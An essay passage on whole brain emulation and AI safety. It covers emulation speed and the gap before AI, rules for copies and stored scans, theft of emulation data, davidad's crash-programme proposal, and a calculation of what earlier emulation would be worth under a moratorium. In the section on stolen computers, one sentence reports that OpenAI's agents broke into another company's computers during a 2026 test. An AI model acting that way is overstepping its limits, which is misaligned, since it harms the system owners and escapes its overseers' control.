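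In Salamon's example, an emulation project has a four-year lead, about as long as the United States had over the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If its emulations thought 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety. At Binder's maximum of five times human speed, they would still have 20 years.

However, speeding up everyone's thinking doesn't help by itself. If careful and careless researchers all think five times faster, AI could arrive in about a fifth of the time, and the careful ones will have done no more work by then. They benefit only when their rivals have to wait for something. Computers are the best example, because a three-month training run would feel like 15 months to researchers who think five times faster, giving them longer to think about each result. Salamon makes a similar point with Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum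 IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the computers wouldn't seem to them to get any faster.

In building safe AI, who is emulated may matter more than how fast the emulations work. Eth expects society to copy people who are unusually intelligent and ethical, at least while the technology is new and the choice is publicly debated. He argues that if a team of these emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. Fast emulations could also give an AI far more examples and feedback to learn human values from.

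That last benefit depends on emulations being cheap. Binder thinks that language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and that researchers who want to learn more can interview living people. At $40,000 an hour, consulting an emulation would cost far more than an interview.

Eth also admits that the market might choose differently from the public. In the economy Hanson describes, owners copy whoever earns the most. Hanson expects the resulting workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and has weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at coordinating. But the economy would also be more competitive, and firms in a tight race to build AI might skip precautions for fear of falling behind.

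Careful emulations could still lose that race to careless ones. Whether the second transition is safer therefore depends more on whether anyone can restrain the careless emulations than on how good the best ones are.

### How long the gap would last

Some of Hanson's critics thought AI would follow emulation within hours, which would leave no time for any of these benefits. Hanson replied in a blog post about his book *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations would experience many centuries in between.

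Hanson estimated that AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level at its past rate of progress. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries is 20 doublings. If emulation arrived halfway through that period, ten doublings would remain. An emulation economy might complete them in ten months, but he expected emulations to think fast enough to experience a career of a century or more during each doubling.

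The time they experience is the number of doublings, times the length of each, times the speed of their thought. Experiencing a century in a month requires thinking 1,200 times as fast as a human. The table keeps Hanson's ten doublings and changes the length of each doubling and the speed of thought.

| Economy doubles every | Speed of thought | Calendar time | Time emulations experience |
|---|---|---|---|
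| Month | 1,200 times human | 10 months | 1,000 years |
| Month | 5 times human | 10 months | About 4 years |
| Year | 5 times human | 10 years | 50 years |

If the economy grows fast and Binder's limit on speed applies, the ten centuries become only about four years. Both emulations and ordinary people have much more time if the economy grows more slowly, which is another reason to prefer slow growth after arrival.

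The figure of ten doublings is also doubtful. If AI were only 20 years from human level at its ordinary pace when emulation arrived, one and a third doublings would remain. If the economy doubled monthly, those would take about 40 days, in which a mind running at five times human speed could do under seven months of thinking.

Hanson assumed that AI progress would keep its present relation to growth in the rest of the economy, but AI research effort has recently been tripling every year while the world economy grows by about 3%. Investors can make one field grow much faster than the rest, and they would have at least as much reason to do so in an emulation economy. Hanson did have good reasons to doubt some critics' claim that extra researchers could shorten the gap to seconds. A million researchers running a million times faster than people would cost as much as a trillion at human speed.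 The evidence he knew also suggested that research output rises with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 times as many would produce ten times the output.

### Preparing for each kind of arrival

People who expect an abrupt arrival with an overhang should prepare early, because thousands of copies could be at work before a legislature first debated them. The most urgent rules would cover how many copies of one person a firm may run, whether each copy must consent, and who may restart a copy from a saved state. Salamon notes that a government could use such restarts to keep people's goals exactly as it wanted them.

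Stored brain scans need rules even earlier, since one success in modelling could turn a whole archive into emulations. A donor who agreed to a scan for medical research in 2035 hasn't necessarily agreed to have an emulation of them put to work in a data centre in 2050. Anyone with a stolen scan and enough computers could also torture a thousand copies of its owner in private.

The choice of the first person to scan matters more if copies of one scan fill all the available hardware. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for choosing that person with great care, because the copy would keep the original's personality and values. It also claims that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence and that the copy would have a perfect memory. Neither claim follows from accurate copying, and a faithful copy would forget things as the original did. Even without these abilities, the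 person scanned could have enormous influence if their copies made up most of the workforce.

A gradual arrival would strengthen the case for adjusting the rules as people learn more about emulations. If only 20 emulations existed, at $40,000 an hour each, doctors could examine every one and officials could correct bad rules before there were thousands. Detailed laws written decades earlier might regulate the wrong thing. For example, a limit of one emulation per data centre would sound strict while each needed 20,000 chips, but once each needed far fewer, operators could get around it by splitting a building full of chips among a hundred small centres.

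Since nobody knows which kind of arrival to expect, governments could write a few basic rules now and have them take effect at a public milestone, such as the first emulated mouse that learns normally. They could then have ten years to add the details. If superintelligent AI was doing the research, they could have only a few months, and the basic rules might be the only ones in place.

The advice also depends on when emulation arrives. If it will come long after AI, a government with limited attention should focus mostly on AI. Preparing for emulation is then worthwhile mainly where it takes few resources or also helps with AI, as better computer security would.

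### Stolen computers and shared research

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked which features of the technology would make it catastrophically dangerous and which policies might make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers make the necessary advances. Earlier emulation looked safer because it would run on slower processors, making its effects more gradual.

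They were less sure that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would help. More emulations would then exist at the start, making their arrival more sudden. But if the emulations came from many different people, no single person's copies would dominate, and that could make up for the suddenness.

Eckersley and Sandberg's other main point is that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time as they protect other property. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, since a successful hacker could gain a workforce or an army.

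The first emulations would be hard to steal. Binder estimates that the data for one emulation would take up three to five petabytes. Copying that over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about four to seven weeks, and the thief would then need about 20,000 chips to run it. A later version that fitted on 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each would take up eight terabytes. The same connection could copy it in under two hours, and the thief could hide the computing much more easily. Security therefore needs to improve as emulations come to need less hardware. It was a discouraging sign in 2026 when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

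Security also affects whether researchers should share their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make emulation safer if the computers are secure, but could make it more dangerous if they aren't. Sharing methods prevents any project from having a long lead to exploit and gives governments less reason to fear a secret rival, but if computers are insecure, it also gives thieves the software they need to run a stolen mind. They tentatively favoured open science and free software. That advice looks riskier now that AI companies could put published learning rules into their next models.

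The 2014 case for an early arrival of emulation also only partly applies now. The aim was to get emulation before computers became much more powerful, but the AI industry has since bought tens of millions of powerful chips. The hardware overhang is therefore already larger than it was in 2014, though an earlier arrival could still keep it from growing further.

### Proposals for a crash programme

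Few specialists expect emulation to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists reasons to think that emulations won't come soon and may well come after AGI, if they come at all. One respondent pointed out that many past projects, including part of Europe's Human Brain Project, had missed their ambitious goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most valuable way for neuroscience to make AI safer, but also the least feasible.

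A researcher known as davidad proposed a plan to speed up whole brain emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses it with him, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Davidad thought the plan might produce human emulations before 2040 if funding were unlimited. The hope was to copy AI safety researchers and run the copies faster, which might help even if nobody slowed AI down.

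The plan depends on leaving out most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Any other signaling that fast must be electrical, and voltages in brain tissue exist only across membranes. Davidad therefore thinks a scan could ignore much of what is inside a cell but would have to show how much of each important protein is in the membranes.

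He was about 70% confident that identifying those proteins would be an obstacle, because there may be dozens of important kinds and microscopes can distinguish only a few fluorescent labels at once. Researchers could build labels that combine several colours, or wash out one set of labels and add another if the tissue survived repeated washing. X-rays from a particle accelerator might scan a whole brain in about a year, but they are much worse at telling proteins apart.

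To test the method, davidad suggested using organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record a living organoid's activity, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. Sandberg worried that a team might keep adjusting its model until it fitted the data, without learning what the model had left out. An organoid also does nothing useful, so matching its activity would be weaker evidence than a copied worm that remembered where to find food.

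A larger problem is that reaction times don't measure learning. Davidad agrees that copies made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. In the discussion below the dialogue, one commenter gave the example of a copy of the physicist Ed Witten that knew all the string theory he knew on the day of the scan but couldn't build on a new idea. The copy would be better at string theory than the language models of the time but couldn't write his next important paper.

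Such a copy might help if people could break hard research into short tasks and pass written notes between them. Davidad is unsure whether that works. He also said he didn't think emulation would save the world even if it could include learning, which is part of why he no longer pursues it.

Other supporters would fund particular inputs to emulation. Salamon thought that hardware was hard to influence and that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra research money could help there. But Salamon also warned that all the inputs speed up brain-like AI too. Eth recommends developing nanoscale neural probes, hypothetical devices that would record chemical and electrical signals throughout a living brain. He thinks they are probably necessary for emulation but not for brain-inspired AI, so developing them would favour emulation.

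That argument is incomplete, because developers of brain-inspired AI could learn a lot from the probes even if they don't need them, especially if the probes revealed how synapses change during learning. Eth replies that the race between emulation and brain-inspired AI is likely to be close, so a small advantage for emulation could decide it. But the race won't be close if AI developers need only one good learning rule.

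### What an earlier emulation would be worth

Binder argues that no realistic crash programme to build emulations would help while AI companies carry on as they are, because AI would be cheaper and better at almost any work an emulation could do. Emulations could matter if governments agreed to a global moratorium on more powerful AI and used the time to build them. Investing now would then be valuable if it made emulations ready before the moratorium collapsed.

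Binder first estimates how much time a $100 million investment would save after AGI arrives.

| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation by then | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 | 0.1 |

The savings are small because Binder expects AGI to redo most of the earlier work faster and better. The last column gives the investment its proportional share of the field's total.

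To put a value on the time saved, let T be the number of months it takes to build an emulation with the investment, and T + D the number without it. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in each short period, however long it has lasted. The chance that it survives for t months is then e^(−ht). The investment makes the difference only if the moratorium collapses after month T and before month T + D, which has probability

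e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + D)) = e^(−hT)(1 − e^(−hD)).

Since 1 − e^(−hD) can't exceed hD, this is at most hDe^(−hT). A very stable moratorium makes the expression small because it would last long enough anyway, and a very unstable one makes it small because it would collapse before the emulation was ready. The expression is largest when h = 1/T, so that the moratorium lasts T months on average. Its value is then

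D/(eT).

For D = 0.3 and T = 12, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Binder uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure, because the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the length that makes the investment most valuable.

Binder gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and a 10% chance that world politics then permits a moratorium, and assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these by 0.3% gives a reduction of three in a million for $100 million. Binder thinks investing $10 million could still be worthwhile but $1 billion would be far too much.

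The formula is sound, but the 12-month figure is hard to reconcile with a moratorium. That figure depends on help from very advanced AI, which governments might have banned or might not trust with the work. If the moratorium began before such AI existed, emulation could take decades, and money could save years. Suppose a large programme cut the time from 20 years to 15. Then T is 180 months and D is 60, and the bound rises to about 12%. Such a programme would cost far more than $100 million, and the moratorium would need to last about 15 years on average, which is much harder to imagine than one year.

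The 0.9% limit applies only to moratoriums whose chance of collapse is constant. A treaty might instead be likely to fail at a renewal date. If the collapse was certain to come between months 11 and 13, with every moment equally likely, an emulation that arrived 0.3 months sooner within that window would be 15 percentage points more likely to be in time. But nobody could plan for such a coincidence years ahead, and an emulation that arrived a week before the collapse would hardly have time to do anything useful.

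A moratorium would also free up hardware. If companies had to stop using their chips for AI, the projected 2026 stock could run up to 2,000 emulations, and the 2027 stock up to 5,000. So the moratorium would give emulations work to do, but it would also make their arrival more abrupt unless it limited how many chips emulations could use.

Some spending on emulation makes sense even without a moratorium. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists cheap projects such as standard tests for brain models and an organisation that tracks trends in the field (from about $1 million). These would speed emulation up only a little but would help governments notice if a mouse emulation was two years away instead of twenty.
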